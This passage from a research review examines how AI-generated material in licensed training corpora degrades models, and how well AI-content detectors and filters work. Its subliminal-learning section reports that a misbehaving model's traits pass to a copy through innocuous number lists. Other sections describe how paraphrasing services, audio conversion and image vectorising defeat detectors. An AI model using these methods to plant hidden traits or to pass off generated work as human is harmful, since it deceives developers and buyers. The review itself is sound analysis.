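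Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, ran similar chains with pictures. They trained StyleGAN2, an image generator, from scratch on 70,000 photographs of faces, shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels. Each later model trained on 70,000 images from its predecessor. They used three scores:

- Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones, so lower is better.
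- Precision is the share of generated images that resemble real ones.
- Recall is the share of real images that resemble something the model can produce, which makes it a measure of variety.

All three got worse with each generation. Faint cross-hatching in the first model's faces also grew stronger.

In the accumulate set-up, the researchers then kept the 70,000 photographs in the training set and added the output of every earlier model. By the fifth generation, the set included 280,000 generated images, 80% of the total. FID still rose, but more slowly, roughly doubling by that point and then levelling off.

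They also tried adding new real data, using a small diffusion model of handwritten digits. Each generation trained on 2,000 new real digits and 2,000 from the previous model. FID settled at the same level whether the first model had trained on 2,000 digits or 3,000, so a weak first model did no lasting harm when half of each generation's training data was synthetic and half was new and real. Stock libraries also keep receiving new human-made data.

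Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replace and accumulate by training language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. The error on held-out stories rose with each generation under replace but stayed level or fell under accumulate. The researchers also tried discarding the old data but generating more each time, so that the training sets were as large as under accumulate. The models still got worse, though more slowly, as the regression theory predicts.

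The same team found a similar contrast in a diffusion model that predicts the shapes of molecules, which they trained for eight generations on 40,000 examples. With variational autoencoders, a simpler kind of image generator, trained on celebrity faces, the error rose slowly even when data accumulated. They also cite work by Gonzalo Martínez and colleagues, who saw image quality fall quickly on a much smaller dataset even though they kept the real data. Accumulating data therefore helps, but how much depends on the model and the size of the dataset.

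Another weakness of the language result is that its "real" data, TinyStories, was written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The experiment therefore measures drift from those models' prose, which is probably more uniform and easier to imitate than human writing.

### One levelling-off, two readings

Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that the levelled-off curve from their face experiment showed collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded that it showed no collapse, because the two groups defined collapse differently.

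Gerstgrasser and colleagues describe the shape of the curve better than Alemohammad and colleagues, who formally define their disorder as a distance from real data that grows with each generation. A flat line does not meet that definition. But the experiment covered only about six generations, too few to rule out a slow further rise.

On the practical question, Alemohammad and colleagues have the stronger case. The generator ended up about twice as far from real photographs as the one trained on those photographs alone, so the extra images made it worse even if the damage stopped there. A later paper, *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024), calls the levelled-off case "mitigated" MADness and describes a training method that prevents even this milder decline by using a model's own output as an example of what to avoid.

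*Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) includes the largest models in these chain experiments. The researchers fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 examples of good answers to users' requests, and continued for ten generations. The models collapsed, which the researchers define as deteriorating until useless, when each generation's data replaced the earlier data, but not when it was added to the earlier data.

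They also tested a case closer to commercial practice, in which the pool keeps growing but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size. Across five kinds of model, including small language models trained from scratch, error on real data fell between its levels in the other two set-ups and usually levelled off. This is mildly reassuring for a developer that samples from a growing library, although Dey and Donoho could not rule out a slow continued rise in their simulation of the same set-up.

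### Mixtures trained once

The experiments closest to a licensed corpus fix the proportions of real and synthetic data and train once.

In one test of their regression theory, Dohmatob and colleagues trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits after replacing some of the correct answers with another network's slightly noisy ones. As the synthetic share rose, extra data helped less and eventually stopped helping. This plateau disappeared only as the share approached zero.

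Their language experiment is closer to commercial practice, and its result is milder. They trained GPT-2-small, a 124-million-parameter model, on children's stories and had it write new stories from the same opening lines. They then trained new models on different mixtures of the two sets and tested them on the original stories. With even moderate amounts of synthetic text, a model needed more data to do equally well. The researchers expected a plateau eventually, but the experiment did not reach one.

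The paper's introduction warns that small quantities of synthetic data can make a model produce "gibberish", but the language experiment shows only slower learning. The 1% figure comes from the regression theory, not this experiment. The synthetic stories were good, which in the theory means a small mismatch and a low floor. The original stories were also synthetic, written by the language model Mixtral, so this experiment has the same weakness as the TinyStories one.

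Kazdan and colleagues found that the effect of synthetic data depends heavily on how much real data there is. They used a fine-tuned copy of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma to generate 100,000 answers, dropped the long ones and kept 55,000. They then fine-tuned new copies on mixtures of these answers and 128 to 12,000 real examples. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding about 1,024 synthetic ones improved the model. With more than 1,024 real examples, adding synthetic ones almost always made it worse. In some cases, removing all the synthetic examples improved the model more than doubling the number of real ones did.

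The synthetic share alone is therefore a poor predictor of harm. With 1,024 real examples, training on a half-synthetic mixture worked better than training on the real data alone. With 12,000, the same thousand synthetic examples would be only about 8% of the mixture but would probably make the model worse. This fits the regression formula. Sampling error dominates when real data is scarce, so even imperfect extra examples help. Once real data is plentiful, synthetic examples mostly add their own mistakes.

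Alemohammad and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulation that repeatedly fitted a bell curve to a mixture of fresh real data and the curve's own output. If the generator favoured typical examples, the number of synthetic examples that could be added without harm stopped growing as the real data grew, so the harmless share shrank.

A developer with a billion images has plenty of data overall, but may have only a few hundred photographs of a rare subject, such as a regional type of fishing boat. AI images could in principle help with such subjects, but they are also likely to be least accurate for them, because the upstream model probably had few photographs of them to learn from.

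Larger models do not seem to resist contamination better, at least when the synthetic share is very high. Li and Zou trained models of 16, 30 and 51 million parameters on text that was 90% synthetic, written by the small model DistilGPT-2. With small and medium amounts of training, the larger models lost more quality relative to models of the same size trained only on real text. Dohmatob and colleagues trained models of 124 to 204 million parameters on synthetic stories alone. The larger ones did better at first, but the smaller ones overtook them beyond about 30 billion tokens.

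The evidence is thinnest for synthetic shares between 1% and 50%, a range that includes both the early Firefly model's 5% and Adobe Stock's 48%. For text, the main results in this range come from the small story models and the Gemma fine-tuning. For images, Ryuichiro Hataya and colleagues replaced part of a real dataset with generated pictures and, according to Gerstgrasser and colleagues, found that models could degrade if the proportion became too high. The most informative test would be to train a large image generator several times on the same number of pictures, with 0%, 5%, 20% and 50% coming from other companies' tools. Published tests of this kind seem to be rare or nonexistent.

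### Synthetic data that improves models

Developers often train on synthetic data deliberately, and it can help a great deal. For *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Pratyush Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite ordinary web pages in other styles, such as an encyclopedia article or a series of questions and answers. Models trained on the original and rewritten pages together learned about three times as fast as models trained on the originals alone. With the same computing budget, their perplexity was more than 10% better. Thao Nguyen and colleagues later used a similar method to make usable web pages that quality filters would have discarded.

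Experiments with reasoning data contrast even more sharply with the chains that collapsed. In 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR, a method in which a language model writes out its reasoning on questions with known answers. They kept the reasoning that led to the right answer, fine-tuned the model on it, and repeated the process. Like Shumailov and colleagues, they trained a model repeatedly on its own output, but theirs improved until it did about as well on a test of common sense as a model 30 times larger fine-tuned to answer directly.

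The main difference is that something outside the generator constrained the output. Zelikman and colleagues used an answer key to decide which reasoning to discard, and each rewritten web page started from facts that a person had written down. Shumailov and colleagues kept everything their model wrote, so every mistake went into the next model's training data. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* makes the general point that fresh real data, or a verifier that helps choose which output to keep, can prevent the decline in chains of models.

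The quality of the synthetic text also matters. Li and Zou first trained models on synthetic text of varying quality, then trained each on the same amount of real text. For the best synthetic text, they had DistilGPT-2 continue 32-token openings with moderate randomness. For the worst, they gave it four tokens and set the randomness so high that the output must have been close to noise. Training on the best text first consistently beat training on real text alone, and the advantage grew with the amount of synthetic text. Developers who make their own data can test such choices in advance. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), for example, is a systematic study of prompts, generators and source texts.

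AI images in a stock library fall somewhere between these cases. Contributors select images that might sell, and Adobe's moderators look for possible infringement, but neither process tests whether an invented harbour looks like a real one. Without a record of which tool made each image, the developer also cannot separate the output of good generators from that of bad ones. Adobe's claim that AI images enhanced Firefly's training data would be plausible if the company chose them to fill gaps in that data.

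### What average scores miss

FID and perplexity summarise performance over a whole test set, so a model can lose rare material while its score barely changes. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore distinguish error averaged over all real data from error on the rare part of it. They add that losing rare material often affects minority groups, whose language and circumstances are less common in the data.

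Shumailov and colleagues explain why models trained on generated data lose rare things first. Suppose one harbour photograph in a million shows a certain type of fishing boat, and a perfect generator reproduces that proportion. If contributors use it to make a million images, they should expect one to show the boat, but there is a 37% chance that none will. With 100,000 images, that chance is 90%. A model trained only on those images would probably never learn what the boat looks like, even though the generator made no mistakes. If the library keeps its photographs alongside the generated images, the boat becomes scarcer but does not disappear.

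Using the same simple model, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that the number of generations before only one kind of example is left grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. For datasets as large and varied as those of commercial developers, they estimated that this would take trillions of generations. Rare subjects disappear much sooner, but Schaeffer and colleagues do not give a timescale for that.

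In the face experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, the error rose only slowly when generated images were added to the real data instead of replacing it. The generated faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but the model apparently stopped producing glasses and other accessories. A developer who checked only the average error could easily have missed this loss.

Choosing attractive images makes the narrowing worse. Alemohammad and colleagues repeated their all-synthetic chain with the generator set to favour typical, better-looking faces. Precision improved compared with the unbiased chain, but recall fell faster, so the pictures looked good but increasingly resembled one another. They count picking the best results by hand as the same kind of bias, which would include a contributor generating ten harbour images and uploading the prettiest. A library that accepts only attractive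 AI images could therefore still make a model's output less varied.

Specialised tests can detect problems that an average hides. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) describes a language model that was trained to write discharge instructions from the records of a Boston hospital, then retrained on its own output for four more generations. One test compared the number of concrete instructions per 1,000 words, such as "follow up" or "avoid", with the number of courtesies, such as "it was a pleasure". If the ratio of instructions to courtesies falls, patients are getting less advice relative to filler, however fluent the text. The title states the paper's overall conclusion, but hospital notes are narrower than most licensed collections, and a model retrained on its own output is an extreme case.

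Models also copy small defects. Cross-hatching spread through the StyleGAN2 faces, possibly because of the generator's design, and it appeared less prominently even when the researchers kept the real photographs in the training data. A faint texture across thousands of pictures is much harder for moderators to spot than a six-fingered hand. Alemohammad and colleagues warn that watermarks, the hidden signals that some companies add to make AI images identifiable, could build up in the same way, but they suggested this for future research and did not test it.

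### Traits that pass through innocuous data

Training data can also carry a trait that has no visible connection with its content. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported an effect they named subliminal learning. They told a language model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After discarding any output that was not a plain list of numbers, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before. They got similar results with a model fine-tuned to behave badly, even after removing numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666.

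The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different base models, and so had not started from the same trained weights. The researchers also showed mathematically that if two models start from identical weights and one changes slightly, a small training step on that model's output moves the other in the same direction, whatever the output is about. The numbers seem to pass on the trait only to a model built in nearly the same way, which is also why a person reading them would find nothing wrong.

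This condition makes the effect unlikely in most of the licensed material that Adobe trains on. Midjourney's weights have no known connection with Firefly's, so a Midjourney image should not pass on hidden traits by this route, though it can still pass on visible ones such as a recurring colour scheme. The risk is greater for a developer that builds on a model with downloadable weights, because it might fine-tune that model on licensed forum posts, some of which users wrote with the same model. Adobe has also trained Firefly Image Model 5 partly on images that it says came from Image Model 5. Those images meet the condition only if the versions shared starting weights, which Adobe has not disclosed. Cloud and colleagues worked mainly with language models, so it is uncertain how far any of this applies to image generators.

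### The gap in scale

These experiments are much smaller than commercial training runs, mostly because training a chain of large models would cost too much. Shumailov and colleagues said they could easily reproduce their results with larger models, but chose not to because of the carbon emissions.

| Experiment | Largest model | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | 125 million parameters, fine-tuned | about 2 million words per generation |
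| Alemohammad and colleagues | generator of 128 × 128 pixel faces | 70,000 photographs at the start |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | 125 million parameters, from scratch | 470 million tokens at the start |
| Dohmatob and colleagues | 204 million parameters, from scratch | over 30 billion tokens in the longest runs |
| Kazdan and colleagues | 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned | about 12,500 examples at the start |

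Meta trained Llama 3, its 2024 language model, on 15 trillion tokens, about 500 times as many as the longest runs in the table and 32,000 times as many as the original TinyStories data. Adobe trained Firefly Image Model 5 on more than a billion images, at least 14,000 times as many as the face experiment started with. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma is closer to commercial size, but Kazdan and colleagues only fine-tuned it, so most of its capabilities came from Google's earlier training.

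Training at a larger scale would help in some ways, because more data reduces the sampling error behind much of the decline in the chains. Commercial generators in 2026 are also far better than the small models in these experiments, so their mistakes are probably less frequent. But Kazdan and colleagues found that synthetic examples hurt when real data is abundant. A model trained on a billion images has little sampling error left, so errors copied from other generators would make up a larger share of its remaining error, even if the total were too small for most customers to notice.

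## Detector tests: how accurately AI-generated text, images and music are recognised

Labels cover only the AI-generated work that contributors declare, so a developer needs a detector to find the rest. The best detectors are now very accurate on text written entirely by AI but less dependable on music, and there is little evidence about how well they work on stock images. In every medium, altering the file can defeat at least some detectors.

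### How detectors work

Most commercial detectors are classifiers trained on human-made and AI-generated examples to score how likely an item is to be AI-generated. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) describes two such detectors for text, GPTZero and Pangram. GPTZero scores a document sentence by sentence. Pangram's developers train it in rounds, adding human texts that it easily mistakes for AI.

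If the human songs in a classifier's training set are mostly classical and the AI songs mostly pop, the classifier may learn to recognise classical music instead of AI-generated music. Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025), working at the streaming service Deezer, avoided this in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* by using the same songs in both groups. They ran each of 25,000 human-made tracks through nine versions of the software that music generators use to compress and rebuild sound. The tune stayed the same, so the classifier could learn only the traces that the software left.

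Many music generators build a recording by repeatedly stretching a compressed version of it, which adds faint peaks at regularly spaced frequencies. Their positions depend on the network's structure, not on the music it was trained on, so a detector can look for them directly. Deezer researchers analysed the effect in *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025).

Some text detectors need no examples of AI writing. They measure a text's perplexity, which is how unpredictable it is to a reference language model. AI text usually has a lower perplexity than human text because generators tend to choose likely words, but perplexity also depends on the subject. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) gives the example of asking a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Those words rarely occur together, so the answer has a high perplexity even though a machine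 wrote it.

Binoculars, the method introduced in that paper, corrects for the subject by running two similar language models over the same text. It compares their predictions for each next word to get a cross-perplexity, which estimates how surprising a machine's own writing would be in that context. The score is:

score = log(perplexity) / log(cross-perplexity)

A low score points to AI. These invented figures show why the division helps.

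| Passage | Log perplexity | Log cross-perplexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather report by a person | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Weather report by a chatbot | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Capybara story by a person | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Capybara story by a chatbot | 3.6 | 4.5 | 0.8 |

On perplexity alone, the chatbot's capybara story looks more human than the person's weather report. A cut-off of 0.9 on the score sorts all four texts correctly. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) explains that users choose the cut-off according to how many human texts they are willing to flag by mistake. The choice of reference models also matters, and *SPADE* (2026) tries Binoculars with three pairs of them.

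Watermarks work differently, because the developer adds a detectable signal to the generator's output. In one common design for text, a secret key determines how the vocabulary is split in two before each word, and the generator picks more often from the favoured half. Someone writing without the key would use about 100 favoured words in a 200-word passage. A passage with 140 would be more than five standard deviations above that average, which almost never happens by chance. For images and audio, the generator makes tiny changes to pixels or sound samples in a pattern that matching software can find.

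Watermark detection produces few false alarms, and their rate is easy to calculate. But it works only on output from generators whose developers add a watermark, and usually only those developers can check for it. Afchar and colleagues suggest that watermarking could stop most casual users from passing off generated music as human-made, though they describe the technique as far from flawless.

Content Credentials are a signed record attached to a file. When a tool exports an image, it can add an entry that names the tool, lists steps such as AI generation or cropping, and includes a digital fingerprint of the image. The tool signs the entry with a cryptographic key, so anyone can check who signed it and whether the image has changed since. Unlike a classifier's score, the record can name the generator. A valid record is strong evidence about an image, but a missing one is almost no evidence,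 because anyone can remove the record by taking a screenshot or saving the image through software that discards metadata.

### Two error rates

A detector's true-positive rate is the fraction of AI-generated items it flags, and its false-positive rate is the fraction of human-made items it flags. Both depend on the threshold, the score above which the detector calls an item AI-generated. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but lets more AI text through, as the Becker Friedman Institute's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) explains.

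Vendors often advertise a single accuracy figure, the share of all items classified correctly. That figure depends on what share of the items is AI-generated. If 5% of a collection is AI-generated, software that never flags anything is 95% accurate.

The true-positive rate alone can be just as misleading. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested an old open-source detector, RoBERTa, which at the middle threshold caught more than 98% of AI-generated passages but also flagged 95% of human ones. A fair comparison fixes the false-positive rate and then measures how much AI-generated work each detector catches.

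### The Workado order

In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, for advertising that its detector could tell human from AI text with 98.3% accuracy. Workado had claimed this accuracy for text from ChatGPT, Claude and other AI systems.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway, not Workado, built the model for an undergraduate thesis and posted it online. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. It scored 98.3% on academic text. On other kinds of text, its best accuracy was 74.5%, and it detected only 53.2% of AI-generated items. Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy, on which the company had never tested the detector.

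The FTC's April announcement described the 53% as an accuracy rate, and an official called the product no better than "a coin toss". The complaint shows that 53.2% was the true-positive rate. If both figures came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the false-positive rate was only about 4%. That would make the detector weak but better than a coin toss, which would wrongly flag about half of the human texts.

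The commission approved the final order by three votes to none. It announced the approval on 28 August, according to MLex's *US FTC gives final approval to consent order with Workado* (2025). The order bars Workado from making claims about a detector's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence, which it must keep. The order also covers image and video detectors and generally lasts 20 years, according to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025). Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order binds only Workado, but the law against deceptive claims applies to every vendor.

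### Text

Jabarian and Imas ran the most useful independent test of commercial text detectors. They collected 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés. Four language models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote a matching set. The researchers set each detector's threshold to keep false positives under a chosen limit. The ranges show the lowest and highest results across the four models.

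| Detector | AI text caught, at most 0.5% false positives | AI text caught, at most 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 99.7–99.9% | 99.7–99.95% |
| OriginalityAI | 77–99% | 86–99.6% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 97–99.8% |
| RoBERTa | under 1% | under 1% |

GPTZero scored zero because it wrongly flagged 0.71% of human passages at every ordinary threshold the researchers tried, so it could meet the 0.5% limit on false positives only by flagging nothing. It would be a good detector for a buyer who could accept a 1% limit. The researchers set the thresholds on the same passages they used for the test, which probably makes all four detectors look slightly better than they are.

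Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human passages at its middle threshold, so its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.15%. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a smaller test with newer language models. Pangram and GPTZero detected all of the AI text and flagged none of the 200 human texts, which came from RAID, a 2024 benchmark. A sample of 200 is too small to rule out a false-positive rate of 1%.

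Neither test involved a model specially trained to write like one person. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) included 30 excerpts from models fine-tuned for literary writing, and GPTZero scored them as more human than Pangram did. Thirty excerpts are too few to measure an error rate, but a publisher's archive could contain text of this kind.

Short passages are harder to classify. On passages under 50 words, Pangram's false-positive rate for restaurant reviews rose to 2.5%, and GPTZero's to 3.3%. GPTZero also missed 44% of the short news items by Claude Opus 4, and Pangram missed 22%, although there were probably only nine such items, judging by the percentages. OriginalityAI would not score some of the short passages. These results matter for forums and review sites, where many posts are that short.

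Paraphrasing had a much larger effect. Jabarian and Imas put the AI passages through StealthGPT, a service that rewrites machine text to look human. GPTZero then missed between 26% and 77% of them, depending on the genre and the model. OriginalityAI missed up to 21% and Pangram up to 5%. Some vendors sell both detectors and tools to evade them. Workado, for example, advertised that it could turn AI text into "undetectable AI content".

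Most AI-assisted text in a licensed archive is probably a mix of human and AI writing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested the detectors Pangram and GPTZero on research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before chatbots were in use, and on versions revised by language models. Neither detector flagged any of the originals. Pangram flagged 64% of the lightly edited versions and GPTZero flagged 38%.

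Whether those flags are errors depends on what the detector is used for. A publisher might reasonably call the abstract human-made because a person did the research and wrote the first version, but a developer that advertises a corpus with no AI-generated text might want it flagged because an AI model chose some of the words. The same detectors flagged 15% and 9% of original abstracts from 2023 to 2025, and it is unknown how many of those authors had used AI.

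Detectors that offer a "mixed" category leave the user to decide whether mixed text counts as AI-generated. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false-positive rates on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed. GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" essays as AI and accepted less confident results.

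Two good detectors can also disagree about real documents. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 articles, of which Pangram had classified 500 as AI-generated and 500 as human-written. The two detectors disagreed on 118. In 108 of those cases, Pangram classified the article as AI-generated and GPTZero classified it as human-written, even with GPTZero's "mixed" results counted as AI. Nobody knew who had written the articles, so the comparison doesn't show which detector was right. It suggests, however, that near-perfect scores on clean test sets won't fully carry over to a news archive.

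Results in other languages can be much worse. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) reports that OriginalityAI wrongly flagged 8% of human-written Arabic articles. After GPT-4o lightly polished the human articles, the detector recognised only 23% of them as human, compared with 90% after a similar polish by Claude Sonnet 4.

There is little evidence on how detectors treat non-native writers. Detectors that look for predictable text might put them at a disadvantage, because they often use common words and simple constructions. *VietBinoculars* (2025) states that Binoculars is not biased against them, but it appears to be repeating an earlier finding. The greater risk may be indirect, because non-native writers have more reason to ask a chatbot to tidy their prose, and light tidying set off the detectors in the tests on abstracts and Arabic articles.

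Independent testing has matched some of the figures that vendors publish but not others. The *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024), by Pangram's developers, claimed 99% accuracy for their detector, and Jabarian and Imas later found results at least that good. The report also said that GPTZero missed 10% of AI text and that OriginalityAI wrongly flagged 9% of human text. Jabarian and Imas found that GPTZero missed at most 3% and that OriginalityAI flagged about 0.1% of human passages at its middle threshold. Both products may have improved between the two tests, but a company's tests of its competitors deserve particular caution.

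Heavy users of AI writing tools are good at recognising AI text, and a panel of them can beat detection software in a controlled test, according to Fortune (2025). But few people have this skill, and no panel could read an archive of millions of articles.

### Music

Afchar and colleagues' first classifier reached 99.8% accuracy on its test set, using snippets less than a second long, but they warned readers about relying on that figure. When they shifted the pitch by up to two semitones, the classifier recognised only 1 to 3% of the tracks rebuilt with two widely used kinds of software, though it still recognised 99% of human tracks. A classifier trained on one family of software usually detected almost no tracks from another. They concluded that the classifier relied on particular traces and labelled a track human if it found none.

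The largest independent test is *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, October 2026), which compared 11 detectors on more than 361,000 tracks, including AI music from ten generators such as Suno and Udio. The researchers trained nine of the detectors and bought access to the other two, which are commercial. To imitate a new product reaching the market, they left one generator at a time out of the training data, then tested the detectors they had trained on that generator's music. They also ran these nine detectors on 8,672 human tracks that musicians had uploaded to the Free Music Archive before 2010.

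| Detector | AI tracks caught | Human tracks wrongly flagged | AI tracks caught, worst unseen generator | Older human tracks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, an image-recognition network | 100% | 0% | 99.1% | 71.6% |
| AST, a transformer | 100% | 0% | 92.6% | 20.2% |
| Deezer's published method | 97.2% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 5.6% |
| Ircam Amplify (commercial) | 71.1% | 9.0% | not tested | not tested |
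| Resemble AI (commercial) | 64.7% | 70.8% | not tested | not tested |

ResNet18, which analyses images of a recording's frequencies over time, was almost perfect in the standard test and on new generators, but it misclassified most of the older human music as AI-generated. It had probably learned what the human recordings in its training set sounded like, including the effects of recording and compression, and classified anything else as AI-generated. A detector can have a false-positive rate of zero on one collection and 72% on another, which is a serious problem for a record label that wants to screen old recordings.

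Deezer's method, which looks for the regular frequency peaks, did far better on the older music. It was unreliable on generators it had not trained on, catching 98% of Suno tracks but only 39% of Udio's and 3% of those from Google's Lyria RealTime.

A Deezer spokesperson put the accuracy of its working detector at 99.8%, according to Dataconomy, and the company claims almost no false alarms. PPC Land reports that Deezer designed it to recognise new generators without training on them. Yet in July 2026 Dugelay, Barand and colleagues wrote in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* that their own detector, Deezer's earlier one and other leading systems all have to learn each generator's traces from examples. Two members of that team work at Deezer.

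Both accounts could be true, since the company's working system may do more than its published research. Liu and colleagues also trained their own copy of the method and gave it only ten-second clips. The method wrongly flagged 0.66% of human tracks with 30-second clips, down from 2.0%. Deezer (2026) says that Sacem, the French royalty society, and other industry companies have tested the detector successfully, but gives no error rates.

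The commercial detectors did worse than advertised. Ircam claims its detector is 99% accurate with fewer than 1% false positives, but Liu and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 9%. It caught every Suno track, but only 7% of those from Riffusion, an open-source generator. Resemble AI's detector did worse than guessing, though the company's main business is detecting faked speech. Because of the cost, the researchers tested both products on a smaller sample of about 6,500 tracks.

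Ordinary processing can also hide AI music. Converting files to MP3 raised the share of AI tracks that Ircam's detector missed from 29% to 64%. Cros Vila, Sturm and colleagues assembled 30,000 tracks for *The AI music arms race* (2025) and found that lowering the sampling rate, a routine step in shrinking an audio file, easily fooled a commercial detector. Deezer's method still worked fairly well after MP3 conversion, but it missed 94% of tracks after Liu and colleagues changed the pitch and speed slightly.

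Dugelay and colleagues built a detector that handles speed changes. Playing a track 10% faster raises every frequency by 10%, so a detector that looks for peaks at fixed frequencies misses them. On a logarithmic scale, this change shifts the whole pattern of peaks without altering its shape. The new detector slides a template along the scale until it matches, which also reveals the size of the speed change. Based on the precision and F1 scores in the paper, it caught about 98% of speed-altered tracks from Suno v5 at a false-positive rate of about 1%. The earlier method caught about 60%, even after training on altered tracks. Pitch-shifted tracks were harder to detect because the usual technique also stretches the sound in time, and the new detector caught only about 16% of them at its default threshold.

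Work that mixes human and AI contributions is hard to recognise in music as well. Liu and colleagues had an AI model remix human recordings according to suggestions from professional musicians. ResNet18 flagged every remix, while Deezer's method missed 37% and Ircam's 40%. *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task* (2026) points out that remixing, compressing or retuning a human recording can also leave traces that a detector might mistake for signs of AI.

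Detectors were generally more accurate on longer clips. One small classifier's false-positive rate fell from 10% to 2% with 30-second clips instead of 10-second ones. Music on television and radio often lacks this advantage because broadcasters play short excerpts under other sound (López-Ayala, Cabello and colleagues, 2026, *AI-generated music detection in broadcast monitoring*).

### Stock images

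The evidence on stock images is much weaker, and some of it is anecdotal. In *Mislabeled AI Assets* (April 2026), graphics_4075, a daily user of Adobe Stock, listed eight pictures that they believed were unlabelled AI images, including a cargo ship at sunset and a drone pilot. The free previews all passed the checkers recommended on Adobe's forum. The checkers apparently recognised the images as AI-generated only from the full-size files, which the user had to buy, and that meant paying the uploaders.

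A volunteer replied that a different checker, Sightengine, had never failed them, even on screenshots. Neither person described testing photographs taken by people, so the thread gives no false-positive rate. The checkers could have caught the full-size images by flagging nearly everything.

The difference has a plausible technical explanation. Liu and colleagues note that researchers first saw the traces of repeated stretching in generated images, where they form a faint checkerboard. A preview is a smaller, compressed copy. Shrinking a picture blends neighbouring pixels and compression discards fine detail, so either can erase the pattern. An aggregator or developer with the full-size files can therefore probably detect more than a customer or journalist working from previews.

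A proper test of image detectors would follow the design that Jabarian and Imas used for text. Researchers could take photographs that a library accepted before image generators were widely used, generate matching pictures with the tools contributors prefer, and report false positive and false negative rates for both full-size files and previews. The set should include retouched photographs, because Adobe lets contributors use AI to extend a background without declaring it.

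### What a pass shows about one item

When an item passes a detector, the software has found no trace of AI generation that it recognises. This is stronger evidence of human authorship if the detector rarely misses AI-generated work of the same kind. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Claude Opus 4 wrote a submitted article unaided. If Pangram, set to a 0.5% false-positive rate, passes the article, that chance falls to about 0.1%. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that a submitted song came from Lyria RealTime. If Deezer's published method passes the song without having trained on that generator, the chance falls only to 19.7%. For a whole corpus, the effect of these error rates also depends on how much of the material is synthetic.

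Dugelay and colleagues warn that wrongly flagging a musician's work as AI-generated can cause lasting financial and reputational harm. They recommend that a person review the evidence before anyone acts on a detector's score.

The changes that defeat detectors are often routine in a library. When a contributor turns an AI picture into a vector drawing, lines and shapes replace the pixels. This removes any checkerboard pattern and any watermark hidden in the pixels, and the new file may not carry the old Content Credentials. The library then resizes pictures for previews and may convert them to another format. In a text archive, someone may rewrite or translate a chatbot's draft, which weakens the word patterns that detectors and text watermarks depend on.

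An aggregator can limit the effect of resizing and conversion on detection by scanning each file as it arrives, before either step, and keeping the result with the file. This does not recover traces that a contributor removed before uploading.

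## Filtering studies: what cleaning a contaminated corpus achieves

A detector's error rates measure how often it misclassifies individual items, but a developer that licenses a whole library needs to know how much AI-generated material remains after filtering.

### Filtering a million items

Suppose a developer licenses a million items, of which 200,000 are synthetic, and runs a detector with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The filter removes 180,000 synthetic items, along with 8,000 of the 800,000 human-made ones. Of the 812,000 items left, 20,000 are synthetic, so the residual contamination (the synthetic share after filtering) is about 2.5%.

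If the synthetic items come from a new generator and the detector catches only half of them, 100,000 get through and make up 11.2% of the filtered corpus.

| Synthetic share before | AI items caught | Items removed | Human items among those removed | Synthetic share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 188,000 | 8,000 | 2.5% |
| 20% | 50% | 108,000 | 8,000 | 11.2% |
| 2% | 90% | 27,800 | 9,800 | 0.2% |

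In the cleanest collection, more than a third of what the filter removes is human work. Losing 9,800 human items out of 980,000 has little effect on training, but if the library treated every flag as proof of cheating, it would wrongly accuse the people who contributed those items.

None of these corpora would support a claim of "no AI content". If 20% of the items were synthetic, a developer could expect to have removed all 200,000 of them only if its detector missed fewer than one in 200,000. Pangram, the best text detector in Jabarian and Imas's test, caught at most 99.95% of AI passages, and at that rate it would miss about 100 of those items. The developer could truthfully say that it had removed everything its detector flagged, or it could publish an estimate of what remains.

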